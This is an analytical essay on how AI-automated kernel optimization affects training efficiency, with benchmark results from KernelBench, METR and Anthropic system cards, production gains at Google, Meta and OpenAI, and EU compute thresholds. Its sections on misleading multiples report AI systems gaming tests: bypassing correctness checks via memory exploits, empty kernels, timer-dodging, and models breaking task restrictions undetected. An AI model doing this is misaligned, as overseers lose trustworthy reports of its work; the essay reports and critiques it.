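Lower-precision arithmetic stores each number in fewer bits, and a chip that supports 8-bit numbers can usually do about twice as many operations a second on them as on 16-bit numbers. Epoch counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. If a study defines peak speed as the 8-bit peak, the gain therefore counts as hardware price-performance. If it uses the 16-bit peak, the same gain counts as systems efficiency, and utilization can exceed 100%. Either convention works as long as the study doesn't mix them. If lower precision means that training needs more tokens, algorithmic efficiency falls and offsets part of the gain. Compute is harder to estimate when developers don't report these details. For MedBERT, a medical language model whose developers reported neither the precision nor whether they used the GPU's specialised matrix cores, Epoch reckons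 that the compute could differ by a factor of four.

In sparse attention, each token draws on only some of the earlier tokens. This changes what the model computes, so the saving in operations is algorithmic. But a new kernel for it may be less optimized than the old one. If sparse attention halves a model's operations but the chips reach only 70% of their former utilization, the net gain is 2 × 0.7 = 1.4x. If engineers later fix the kernel, the remaining 1.43x counts as systems efficiency. A study that estimates operations as 6 × weights × tokens would record no saving, because that formula counts multiplications by the weights but omits the products between pairs of tokens, which are the operations sparse attention cuts.

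Speculative decoding increases the number of operations. If the large model checks five tokens proposed by a draft model and keeps three, the arithmetic for the other two is extra, as is the draft model's work. Generation can still finish sooner because memory traffic limits its speed. Only the operations behind the kept tokens count as useful, so the speedup is a gain in systems efficiency. The gain mostly affects serving, but it also applies to training when a model learns from text that it or another model generated.

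The hardest case is an architecture that is practical only with a fast kernel written for it. Suppose a new design needs a third of the operations, but with generic kernels it runs at 8% utilization where the old design ran at 40%. It would cost 1.67 times as much to train, so nobody would use it. Then a good kernel raises its utilization to 40%. In the developer's records, utilization is unchanged and operations are down by 3x, so the whole gain looks algorithmic, although it depended on the kernel. Something similar seems to have happened with long inputs. According to the 2026 essay, the original attention design needed so much memory that utilization would have fallen towards zero beyond a certain input length, but changes to the design made long inputs practical.

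In this example, neither the kernel nor the architecture helps without the other, so the data don't determine how to divide the credit. One convention for dividing it is the Shapley value, which averages a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could have been added. Ho and colleagues used it in 2024 to divide progress between compute and algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, it gives the kernel and the architecture half the credit each, or √3 ≈ 1.73x. An automated system that makes kernels for unusual architectures easy to produce could therefore matter more than its measured speedups suggest, because researchers could try designs they would otherwise have rejected as too slow.

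Algorithmic efficiency may also depend on the scale of training. Epoch's overview describes small-scale experiments in which the transformer, the design behind current language models, needed 6.3 times fewer operations than an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times fewer at 3 × 10¹⁶. If such advantages keep growing with scale, a kernel gain that makes a larger run possible also raises measured algorithmic efficiency, and simply multiplying the factors understates the kernel's effect. The experiments were far smaller than commercial training runs, so the effect at commercial scale is uncertain.

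### Legal thresholds in operations

The European Union's AI Act also sets its thresholds in FLOP. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks (WilmerHale, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). A lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose.

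Faster kernels do not change how many operations it takes to train a given model, so they don't move it across either legal threshold, but they do make the thresholds cheaper to reach. At 40% utilization, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7.0 million H100-hours, and at 50% it takes 5.6 million. More developers can then afford to cross a threshold, and the kernel gain affects how the law applies when they do.

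This kind of threshold does not count algorithmic gains. At the central estimate of 6x a year, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 1.7 × 10²⁴ a year later, well under the threshold. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that the Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". The Act does not rely on compute alone, and the legal test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*, and a provider above the threshold can argue from its model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk.

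Kernel gains can affect a run's reported compute, depending on how the provider counts it. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines allow providers either to count operations from the architecture or to estimate them from the chips they used, with a permitted error of 30%. If a run used 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 50% utilization, a provider that calculated from chip time with an old utilization rate of 40% would report 0.88 × 10²⁵, below the 10²⁵ threshold. The true figure is 25% above the reported one, which is within the permitted error. Counting from the architecture would give 1.1 × 10²⁵ regardless of kernel efficiency.

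Official compute also depends on which operations are counted. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defines training compute as all the operations executed and recommends counting only the main pre-training run. The EU also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. If every executed operation counts, software that avoids recomputing intermediate results lowers a model's official compute, while speculative decoding during data generation raises it, even though both make the work faster. Efficiency gains in serving finished models to users, such as those OpenAI reports, don't change the count.

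## What tests of kernel-writing models measure

Estimating how much automated kernel work adds to effective compute requires a measured speedup. Most published speedups come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that software scores automatically. Some of these speedups are now in the hundreds of times, while the matrix kernel that AlphaEvolve improved for Gemini's training became only 23% faster. Most of that difference comes from the code the benchmarks start from.

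### KernelBench

Stanford published KernelBench in February 2025. Each of its 250 problems consists of a PyTorch program and the exact size of its inputs. The model has to return a program that gives the same result in less time, and it chooses which operations to rewrite and in which language. The problems come in three levels:

- Level 1: 100 single operations, such as a matrix multiplication
- Level 2: 100 short sequences of operations, which a good kernel can fuse
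- Level 3: 50 complete network designs, such as the image model AlexNet and the small language model MiniGPT

Level 1 leaves little room for improvement because PyTorch already uses expert-tuned kernels for many single operations. On Level 2, models can gain speed by fusing operations, which PyTorch doesn't do in its ordinary mode.

The benchmark's score, fast_p, is the fraction of problems for which the model's kernel is correct and more than p times as fast as PyTorch. Suppose a model attempts ten problems and eight of its kernels are correct, with speedups of 0.5x, 0.8x, 0.9x, 1.01x, 1.2x, 1.5x, 3x and 12x. Its fast_0, the share of correct kernels, is 80%, its fast_1 is 50%, and its fast_2 is 20%. Researchers usually quote fast_1, which gives the 1.01x kernel the same credit as the 12x one. Every problem also counts equally, regardless of how much of a real system's running time the operation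 would take.

Stanford first gave each model a single attempt per problem and timed the results on an L40S, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. These are some of the fast_1 scores:

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 1, against compiled PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 5% | 0% | 18% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10% | 7% | 2% | 29% |
| OpenAI o1 | 10% | 24% | 12% | 28% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 12% | 36% | 2% | 38% |

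Most kernels failed on correctness, before speed was considered. The reasoning models, o1 and R1, got fewer than 55% of their kernels wrong, while the other models got more than 70% wrong. The reasoning models did better mainly because their code crashed or failed to compile less often. All the models had similar trouble getting the right answer from code that ran. Researchers at Stanford suspect that the models had seen too little CUDA, which makes up only 0.073% of The Stack, a large public collection of code.

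Testing a model on a single attempt also doesn't reflect how engineers work. When Stanford returned compiler errors and profiler measurements to the models and let them try again, the best fast_1 scores on the three levels rose from 12%, 36% and 12% to 43%, 72% and 18%. Repeated attempts without feedback helped too, raising DeepSeek-V3's score on Level 2 from 4% to 37% when it had 100 attempts per problem. But on 34 variants of convolution, an operation common in image models, it never produced a correct kernel in 100 attempts. This would be expected if its chance of success per attempt was tiny. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, while a model that succeeds 0.01% of the time has a 1% chance.

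The score also depends on the chip. R1's Level 2 kernels beat PyTorch on 36% of problems when run on an L40S and 47% when run on an A10G, another Nvidia GPU.

### METR's study and more recent scores

METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*, published in the same month, used the same benchmark but reported much better results. METR removed 43 problems it considered poor tests, added workloads modelled on frontier AI systems, and kept the best of several results for each problem. The average speedup was 1.81x, which means 45% less running time.

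Stanford's low scores and METR's 1.81x are compatible because they measure different things. Stanford's first test counted how often a single attempt beat PyTorch. METR measured how much faster the code became after a search, and it kept the original program wherever the search failed, so no problem scored below 1x. A developer would also keep the original in that case, which makes METR's measure closer to practical use.

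The search was also cheap, at very roughly $24 per kernel. If an H100 costs $2 an hour, a 1.81x speedup saves about 90 cents an hour, and METR's break-even point was 27 hours.

Both studies tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so they are now mainly of historical interest. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists March 2026 scores for KernelBench's 50 complete network designs. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote correct code for 98% of them and beat PyTorch on 62%. Gemini 3.0 Pro reached 88% and 50%, and DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale reached 90% and 32%. All three models ran inside Kernel-Smith, a framework for generating kernels, so their scores are not strictly comparable with o1's 12% from a single attempt. But even with feedback, the best score in 2025 was 18%, so better models probably account for most of the rise.

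Models now fail differently than they did in early 2025, when the usual problem was that their code didn't work. Opus 4.6 got only one of the 50 problems wrong, but for 18 others it wrote correct code that was no faster than PyTorch.

### Anthropic's two speed tests

Anthropic has repeated the same test for more than a year, which makes it one of the better records of how quickly this skill has improved. According to *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x by April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

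Anthropic warns that the result "should not be read as a real-world training speedup", because its size depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. It considers comparisons among models and with the human more informative than the speedup multiple. That seems right, because slow starting code inflates every result and so doesn't explain why one model gets 3x and a later one 52x from the same program.

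Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes alongside new models, describe what appears to be the same test, with the same human estimate for 4x. In the *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, the task is to speed up the training of a small language model on an ordinary processor (CPU). If this is the same test, the 52x speedup involves no GPU kernels. It measures general performance engineering, which overlaps with kernel writing but doesn't require knowledge of CUDA or GPU memory.

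The system cards also include a test that Anthropic calls the kernels task. The company describes it only as a kernel optimization challenge, without saying what the kernel computes. It set a threshold of 100x and estimated how long a human would need to reach various speedups: about one hour for 4x, eight hours for 200x and, in later cards, 40 hours for 300x. The published scores from Opus 4.5 onwards include these:

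| Model | Small-model training code | Kernels task, best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5x | 252x |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34x | 190x |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.7x | 372x |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 69.6x | 431x |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.5x | 449x |

The speedups in the two columns can't be compared, because a 4x speedup takes a human about an hour on the kernels task but four to eight hours on the training code. Speedup isn't proportional to effort within the kernels task either. Anthropic estimates that a human achieves a 200x speedup in the first eight hours and multiplies that by only 1.5 in the next 32.

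The kernels column shows the best result from many runs, and that result depends on the scaffold, the software that prompts the model, runs its code and returns the results. Anthropic ran 30 trials of each evaluation for Opus 4.6, according to its *System Card* (2026). The model scored below its predecessor with the standard scaffold, but switching to an experimental one more than doubled its best score, to 427x. Anthropic took this as a sign that its tools, rather than the model, had limited the score.

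Anthropic originally used these tests to rule out that a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, the point at which its safety policy called for stronger precautions. A model that couldn't optimize a kernel was clearly short of that. A high score is much weaker evidence that a model has reached it, because optimizing one kernel is a small part of a researcher's job.

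The test stopped being useful for this purpose with Opus 4.5, whose average on the kernels task exceeded the 100x threshold. Anthropic judged the whole suite of tests to be saturated or nearly so, and in February 2026, with the Opus 4.6 card, it said it was discontinuing the tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, dated July, still includes the numbers, but only for comparison with earlier models. Opus 5 passed the top human thresholds on every task except forecasting time series and writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed in September, so the July records may not be the latest.

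Anthropic replaced the tests with evidence from its own work. For Opus 4.6 it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. For Opus 5 it relied on employees' daily experience of the model, a combined index of benchmark scores, and internal measures of how much AI speeds up its research. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was not close to replacing its researchers and that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress. A model can evidently achieve a 449x speedup on a kernel without coming close to doubling the pace of research.

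The kernels task may also be close to a ceiling. Opus 4.6 (with the experimental scaffold), Mythos 5 and Opus 5 all have best scores between 427x and 449x. Either the models have similar ability or the kernel can't be made much faster, and Anthropic has not published a hardware bound that would show which is true.

To address the training test's weakness, Anthropic added a harder version that starts from already optimized code. Mythos 5 reached a speedup of 8.4x and Opus 5 reached 14.2x. Anthropic doesn't say explicitly whether the starting point is the expert solution that defines the 4x mark. If it is, Opus 5's total speedup over the original code is about 57x, fairly close to the 68.5x it achieved when it started from the original. The same final program would therefore count as 57x or 14x depending on which code it is compared with.

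### KernelBench-Mega

A newer benchmark, KernelBench-Mega, tests whether models can write a megakernel, a single kernel that does all the work of producing one token. A megakernel fuses all the operations, so it needs only one launch instead of one per operation.

Jack Clark reports in *Import AI 464*, his newsletter on AI research, that in the summer of 2026 Claude Fable 5 achieved an 18.71x speedup over an optimized PyTorch baseline on an RTX PRO 6000, an Nvidia workstation GPU. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 14.4x, the open model GLM-5.2 reached 11.14x and GPT-5.5 reached 4.34x. Fable 5's entry was the first to use one kernel launch per token, while the other high-scoring entries used between 4 and 14. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes Fable 5, regards the result as a sign of progress towards AI systems that can build themselves.

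Fable 5's single-launch kernel is impressive engineering, but it is only 1.3x as fast as Opus 4.8's kernel, which used several launches. The same technique would probably save less time in a large model serving many users, where individual kernels run for longer and hide more of the launch overhead.

One person runs the benchmark outside a full-time job. In a request for $15,000 on the grant site Manifund, the maintainer describes it as a check on AI companies that would otherwise evaluate their own work. The maintainer publishes a full transcript of every run and audits each result for cheating, partly with another AI model, before it reaches the leaderboard. These audits have disqualified several impressive results. A related set of problems scores kernels against the performance limit set by each GPU's hardware.

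The maintainer also records how many tokens a model uses, since a 15x speedup that took 800,000 tokens is a different achievement from one that took 100,000. Few published speedups are reported with token counts.

### How a large multiple can mislead

A kernel's measured speedup depends partly on how slow the baseline was. If a new kernel does the same computation s times as fast as the old one on the same chip, the old one was running at no more than 1/s of the hardware bound. The baseline therefore reached at most 5.3% of the possible speed if the speedup was 18.71x, 1.9% if it was 52x, and 0.22% if it was 449x. This limit does not apply when the new kernel avoids some of the computation, as some did by skipping the zeros of a diagonal matrix.

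Starting code this slow is easy to write. On a CPU with 16 cores that can each process eight numbers at once, a plain program that uses one core and handles one number at a time leaves a factor of 128 unused, even before memory use is considered. A model that spreads the work across the whole chip will get a very large speedup with standard techniques. No developer would train a frontier model on code that slow, so this speedup isn't available in frontier training.

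#### Baselines that look stronger than they are

In Stanford's first results, every model scored higher on Level 1 when its kernels were compared with compiled PyTorch than with ordinary PyTorch, even though compiled PyTorch seems the harder baseline to beat. R1's score rose from 12% to 38%. Stanford found that compiled code carries some extra overhead each time it runs, which can be significant when the kernel itself is very short.

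#### Tiny inputs

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab found that dozens of problems in the original benchmark finished within microseconds on an H100, so launching a kernel could take longer than running its computation. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, took 0.013 milliseconds. If 0.010 milliseconds of that were overhead, a kernel that did the arithmetic three times as fast would show a speedup of only 1.18x. A program that avoided some of the overhead could show a much larger speedup without computing anything faster, but the gain would vanish on realistic inputs.

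The lab's revised version, KernelBench v0.1, enlarges the inputs so that problems on the first two levels take between 1 and 15 milliseconds. ReLU now takes 6.97 milliseconds, so 0.010 milliseconds would be about 0.14% of its runtime. Scores from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable, even though the problems have the same names.

#### Loose tolerances and trivial answers

One reason METR removed problems from the benchmark was that the correct outputs were about as small as the benchmark's tolerance of 0.01. If every correct output is below 0.01, a kernel that always returns zero can pass without doing the computation, and it will be extremely fast.

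Other problems reduced to a constant. The softmax operation turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1, so the mean of 1,000 such fractions is always 0.001. A program that computes this mean can be replaced by one that just writes 0.001. The optimization is valid because the answer is right for every input, but it doesn't demonstrate skill at kernel engineering. In other problems, the outputs hardly changed when the random inputs did, so testing on five sets of inputs was little better than testing on one.

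METR and the Stanford lab disagreed about how many problems to discard. METR dropped 43, while the lab kept some of those METR had flagged, arguing that large reductions and redundant operations also occur in real programs, and repaired most of the others. It replaced two on Level 1. The lab also added an option to draw test inputs from several distributions, including ones with extreme values, which are more likely to expose a kernel that is only approximately correct.

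#### Exploited tests

A model that searches for the highest score can also find ways to get it without speeding anything up. In the best-known case, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer in February 2025, a system that used language models to turn PyTorch operations into CUDA kernels and refine them over many rounds. Sakana claimed speedups of 10x to 100x over PyTorch. Within days, outsiders reran some of the fastest kernels and found that the gains weren't real. Sakana acknowledged that its system had bypassed the evaluation's correctness check by exploiting how the code handled memory.

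The empty kernels that the Stanford lab found used an exploit of this kind, passing because the reference program's answer was still in memory. They take almost no time to run, so a search that keeps the fastest candidate that passes will select them over every kernel that does the computation. The largest speedups in a set of results are therefore the most likely to be false.

Timers have a similar weakness. Because the CPU queues work without waiting for the GPU, a program has to wait explicitly for the GPU to finish before it reads the clock. If a kernel puts its work in a different queue from the one the timer waits for, the timer stops early and may measure little more than the time taken to submit the work.

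The lab also saw models call an existing library instead of writing a kernel, or write a kernel and never use it. It fixed the loopholes it found, but new ones kept appearing. It recommends that a person inspect any high-scoring kernel.

Anthropic had a form of the same problem with two easier versions of its kernels task, which restricted the kinds of optimization the model could use. The scaffold repeatedly encouraged the model to look for further improvements, which often led it to break the restrictions, and the grader didn't detect this. Anthropic dropped both versions from the Opus 4.5 card because the scores reflected both skill and willingness to ignore instructions, and it observed the same behaviour in Opus 4.6. It considers the unrestricted version reliable, since that version has no such rules to break.

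### Evidence for the first link

The tests establish fairly well that models can write faster versions of code that nobody has tuned, which is the first link in the feedback loop. Several organisations have measured this with different problems, and scores rose sharply between early 2025 and mid-2026. Anthropic's comparison with a skilled human also uses the same starting code for both. Exploits and poor problems make individual results doubtful, but they don't plausibly explain the whole trend, particularly because test designers closed many of the loopholes over the same period.

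How relevant a benchmark speedup is to a developer depends on the code the developer already runs. Many of Meta's specialised operators rely on slow generic code, much like a benchmark's PyTorch baseline. For those operators, a speedup measured on KernelBench is a reasonable guide to what a model could do, provided the inputs are realistic in size.

These tests are weaker evidence about the main matrix and attention kernels, which developers optimize heavily. METR estimates that developers spend several engineer-years optimizing each architecture, whereas Anthropic's scale of human effort for the kernels task stops at 40 hours. Outperforming one person's week of work is little evidence that a model could outperform a team's work over several years. Level 1 of KernelBench is a closer test because its baseline often includes expert kernels. Even with feedback, the best model on Level 1 beat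 PyTorch on only 43% of problems in 2025. Anthropic's harder training test also begins with optimized code, but the code is for a small model on a CPU.

The tests also don't measure the consequences of a mistake. A slightly wrong kernel gets an undeserved score in a benchmark, but in a training run it could degrade a model that cost millions of dollars to train, and the developers might not discover why. A company that lets a model try hundreds of candidates and keeps the fastest therefore needs better checks than most benchmarks have had. Unlike a benchmark designer, the company doesn't have to choose a baseline, because it can time its own system before and after the change.

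## Gains reported from production systems

Google, Meta and OpenAI have published before-and-after figures for production gains, meaning improvements in their live training or serving systems. The baseline is usually code that the company's own engineers had already worked on. The gains range from 0.7% to over 60%, far below the multiples in the benchmarks. The percentages apply to systems ranging from a single ads model to all of Google's data centres.

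### Google's AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves programs by evolutionary search. It keeps a population of candidate programs, has language models modify the better ones, and tests the results. According to the system's white paper, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the user supplies a working program and marks the blocks of code that the system may change. The user also supplies an evaluation function, which runs any version of the program and returns one or more scores.

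The rest of the process is automatic. A sampler picks a parent program from a database, adds a few other good programs as inspiration, and puts them all in a prompt with their scores. A language model replies with edits, each giving a passage of old code and its replacement. Software applies the edits, scores the new program and stores it in the database, where it may become a parent later. New programs first go through small tests that take little computation, and only those that do well go on to tests that take more. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced many quick suggestions, and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro added occasional better ones. A search needs thousands of model responses, compared with millions for Google's earlier system, FunSearch.

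#### The matrix kernel

Google applied AlphaEvolve to a matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini on its TPUs. The kernel cuts its inputs into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices, the chip's memory and any other operations the compiler has fused into the kernel. Google's engineers had written a heuristic, a rule that picks tile sizes for any shape. Software could instead time many tile sizes and keep the fastest, but that interrupts researchers whenever a shape changes.

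AlphaEvolve rewrote the heuristic and timed each version on real TPUs. The team collected input shapes from the kernel's actual users, gave half of them to the search and kept the other half to test the result. Because the heuristic only decides how to divide the matrices, a bad version could slow the kernel but couldn't make its answers wrong. The final heuristic sped up the kernel by an average of 23% over the engineers' version, and Google deployed it. Novikov and colleagues report a "corresponding" 1% reduction in Gemini's overall training time.

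A 1.23x speedup saves 1 − 1/1.23 = 18.7% of the kernel's own time. If that saving cut total training time by 1%, the kernel took up 1% ÷ 18.7%, or about 5%, of training time before the speedup. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have shortened training by only about 5%.

This estimate of the kernel's share is rough. The 1% is rounded, so the actual figure could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%, which gives a share between 2.7% and 8%. The 23% is an average over input shapes, and Gemini may use some shapes much more than others. If the gain on its most common shapes was only 5%, the kernel's share would be about 21%. Novikov and colleagues don't explain whether they timed whole training runs or calculated the 1% from a profile.

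On the example run of 4.4 million H100-hours, a 1% gain would save 44,000 chip-hours, or $88,000 at $2 an hour. That is perhaps a few months of a senior engineer's pay. The white paper puts the manual work that AlphaEvolve replaced at "several months of dedicated engineering effort". Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the public announcement, puts it at "weeks of expert effort", and both report that the automated version took days.

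#### FlashAttention

AlphaEvolve also optimized FlashAttention for a language model that Google serves on GPUs. It edited the compiler's intermediate output, which engineers rarely touch because its format is meant for debugging. The kernel became 32% faster, and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs became 15% faster. Google DeepMind's announcement gives the first figure as "up to" 32.5%. The combined speedup must be between 1.15x and 1.32x, and would be about 1.23x if each part had taken half the original time.

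Software compared every candidate with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. Novikov and colleagues report a speedup on a production workload, but they describe the work as showing the "potential" for such optimizations in compilers. They don't report deploying it or give a figure for the whole model, so it doesn't yet count as a production gain.

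#### Data-centre scheduling

The third gain has nothing to do with kernels. Borg, Google's cluster manager, assigns jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept another job, even if many of its processors are idle, and engineers call the idle part stranded. AlphaEvolve evolved the function that ranks the available machines for each job. If c is the fraction of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the fraction of its free memory, the function is:

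score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The sum of the last two terms is smallest when c equals m, so the function favours machines where the job would take equal shares of the processors and memory. A machine where the job would take 20% of each scores −2.4, and one where it would take 10% of the processors and 40% of the memory scores −4.75, so Borg ranks the first machine higher.

Google tested the function in a simulator on recent workloads that had not been used in the search, then rolled it out to every data centre. Measurements after the rollout matched the simulation and showed that the function recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's fleet-wide computing resources. This is the best-documented of Google's gains because it is the only one for which the white paper describes measurements after deployment. It probably adds little to AI training, though, because the function accounts only for processors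 and memory, not accelerators.

#### Later updates

Google has since applied AlphaEvolve more widely without publishing a new figure for Gemini's training. When Google offered the system to outside customers in December 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) repeated the earlier figures of 0.7%, 23% and 1%. Google DeepMind's May 2026 update, *AlphaEvolve*, describes the system as a regular tool in the design of new TPUs. It also reports that AlphaEvolve found better rules for what to keep in a cache, in two days instead of months, and cut the extra data that the Spanner database writes to storage by 20%. *AI-PROPELLER* (Ananda, Gupta and Grossman, 2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to evolve the rules by which a compiler arranges code in large programs. This ordinary infrastructure work saves Google money but is little evidence of how fast Google can train the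 next Gemini.

The training speedups in the May update came from customers. Schrödinger, whose software simulates molecules, trained its models of the forces between atoms roughly four times as fast. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformer models and improved the model's quality. Klarna's search tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks, and the company's engineers describe the results as "deep architectural rewrites" (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). If the architecture changed, the new model does different mathematics, so much of the doubling is algorithmic efficiency.

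### Meta's KernelEvolve

KernelEvolve's published gains are larger than Google's and come from recommendation models, which Meta uses to choose adverts. In April 2026, Meta reported that the system had raised the inference throughput of its Andromeda ads model on Nvidia GPUs by over 60% after hours of search, where experts would have needed weeks. Meta also reported that the system had raised the training throughput of another ads model by over 25% on MTIA, Meta's own family of accelerators.

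KernelEvolve can use earlier candidates in its search tree when it generates a new one. It may continue from the parent's history, compare the new candidate with its siblings to find out why one is faster, or do both.

The system keeps a library of rules for valid kernels, general advice on tuning and debugging, and manuals for each chip. It uses the profiler's report on a candidate to decide which documents to look up. If a kernel is waiting on memory, the system looks up the chip's memory documentation, and if there is a compiler error, it looks up debugging advice. When the search for a kernel succeeds, the system adds a short description of what worked to the library, so a later search on a similar operator can start from there. Meta expects that supporting a new chip will mostly mean collecting the right documents.

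Meta measured the 60% gain against a strong baseline, a model that already used compiled PyTorch and vendors' libraries and whose kernels Meta described as highly optimized. *KernelEvolve* (2025), the paper by the team that built the system, reports much larger gains over plain PyTorch, up to 17x overall and 4.6x for a simple version of attention in Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta language model. Meta does not describe the baseline for the 25% gain on MTIA. If the old kernels there were a first attempt at writing for a new chip, that gain would be much easier to get.

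KernelEvolve's 1.6x throughput gain on the Andromeda model means 37.5% less time per request, so by Amdahl's law the improved kernels must have taken at least 37.5% of the time before. Agarwal and colleagues found that kernels an AI model could plausibly improve took 58% of their recommender's running time. If Andromeda's share were the same, those kernels would need to run about 2.8 times as fast on average to give 1.6x overall. This is well above the 1.55x median speedup that Agarwal and colleagues assumed, and they estimated realistic savings of only 8.6% for their recommender.

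Meta may have picked its best case, or a long search on production code may do better than the rates Agarwal and colleagues used. Some of the throughput gain may also have come from removing delays between kernels, which kernel time doesn't include.

Meta hasn't published what share of its ads computing Andromeda uses. If the model took 10% of the chip-hours that Meta spends on ads inference, a 1.6x speedup would save 3.75% of those chip-hours. Meta's system for ranking ads often includes more than 1,500 distinct models, according to *KernelEvolve*, so one model's speedup is a poor estimate of the whole system's.

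KernelEvolve also helps by supplying missing kernels, a benefit that throughput figures don't capture. Meta's ads models use over 200 kinds of preprocessing operation, and if an accelerator lacks a kernel for even one of them, Meta has to do the preprocessing on separate CPU servers and send the results over the network. For one MTIA model, this raised the response time of the slowest 1% of requests from 61 to 97 milliseconds. A kernel that fills the gap can determine whether Meta can use the chip for that model, even if its benchmark results are mediocre.

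### OpenAI's serving stack

OpenAI's published gains concern the software that serves its language models, and OpenAI credits the models with much of the work. It reported the first gain with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), the company used to split the requests on each GPU into a fixed number of chunks so that large and small requests could share the GPU without leaving some of its cores idle, but no single number suits every mix of requests. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, analysed weeks of production traffic and wrote new rules for dividing the work, which raised token generation speeds by over 20%.

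The speedup OpenAI reported came from a change in load balancing, several layers above the kernels. The baseline was simple, and an engineer with the same traffic data might have improved on it too. OpenAI also doesn't define "token generation speeds", which could mean tokens per second for each user or for each GPU. These two measures can move in opposite directions when the batch size changes.

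The second set of gains came with GPT-5.6 in July 2026. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the family's largest model, found work in the forward pass (the computation that turns inputs into next-token predictions) that the serving software could do in advance, skip or run in parallel. It also reports that Sol "autonomously rewrote and optimized" production kernels. OpenAI says these changes together cut end-to-end serving costs by 20%, a 1.25x gain in output per dollar. OpenAI had trained Sol specifically to write kernels in Triton and in Gluon, a related language, and it uses a tool called FpSan to help check the new kernels' arithmetic.

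Sol's other measured contribution was a better draft model for speculative decoding. It designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's size and structure, started the training runs, and intervened when hardware failed or training became unstable. OpenAI says the new draft model raised token-generation efficiency by more than 15%. Because the draft model is a neural network, this was a small piece of machine learning research as well as performance engineering.

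OpenAI's July account also reports gains without giving figures. It says that load balancing "dramatically reduced" the cost of serving, and that Sol now tunes settings such as batch sizes for each type of workload, where engineers had relied on broad rules. OpenAI also changed the software that lets its models use tools, for example by limiting the output of each tool to 10,000 tokens by default. This makes tasks cheaper by shortening the context, but it doesn't make the chips more efficient.

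The 20% is the most useful of OpenAI's figures because it is measured against the whole cost of serving. But OpenAI doesn't give the baseline's date or say which of the three GPT-5.6 models the figure applies to.

### Claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's newest flagship, GPT-6 Astra, came out in September 2026, but the speed claims for it do not measure gains from automated kernel optimization. On 1 October, Harris (2026), writing for Nvidia in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, announced a mode that generates tokens up to eight times as fast as Astra's Standard mode on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Harris quotes Philippe Tillet, OpenAI's inference lead, as saying that Astra can write "high-performance kernels" for these chips.

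The 8x figure compares two currently available ways of running the same model, so it does not isolate the effect of those kernels. An operator can also make each user's tokens arrive faster by serving fewer users per chip. OpenAI's earlier Fast mode for GPT-5.5 in Codex illustrates how this can work, producing tokens 1.5 times as fast at 2.5 times the price. Better kernels may well help Ultrafast, but neither company has published how much.

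*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, reports that in a simulation Astra completed computer tasks in about 47% less time than GPT-5.6 Sol, or roughly 40 minutes per task instead of 75. Because these are different models, the gain may come from taking fewer steps rather than from faster kernels.

No comparable production figure appears to be public for Claude or Gemini 4. Anthropic's 52x speedup came from a fixed test, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a real training gain.

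### The claims as multipliers

Converted to output multipliers, the main claims look like this:

| Improvement | Published figure | Multiplier | What it applies to | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, tiling heuristic | 23% kernel speedup | 1.23x | One matrix kernel | Engineers' heuristic |
| Google, tiling heuristic | 1% less training time | 1.01x | All of Gemini's training | Same |
| Google, FlashAttention | 32% speedup | 1.32x | One attention kernel | Compiler's output |
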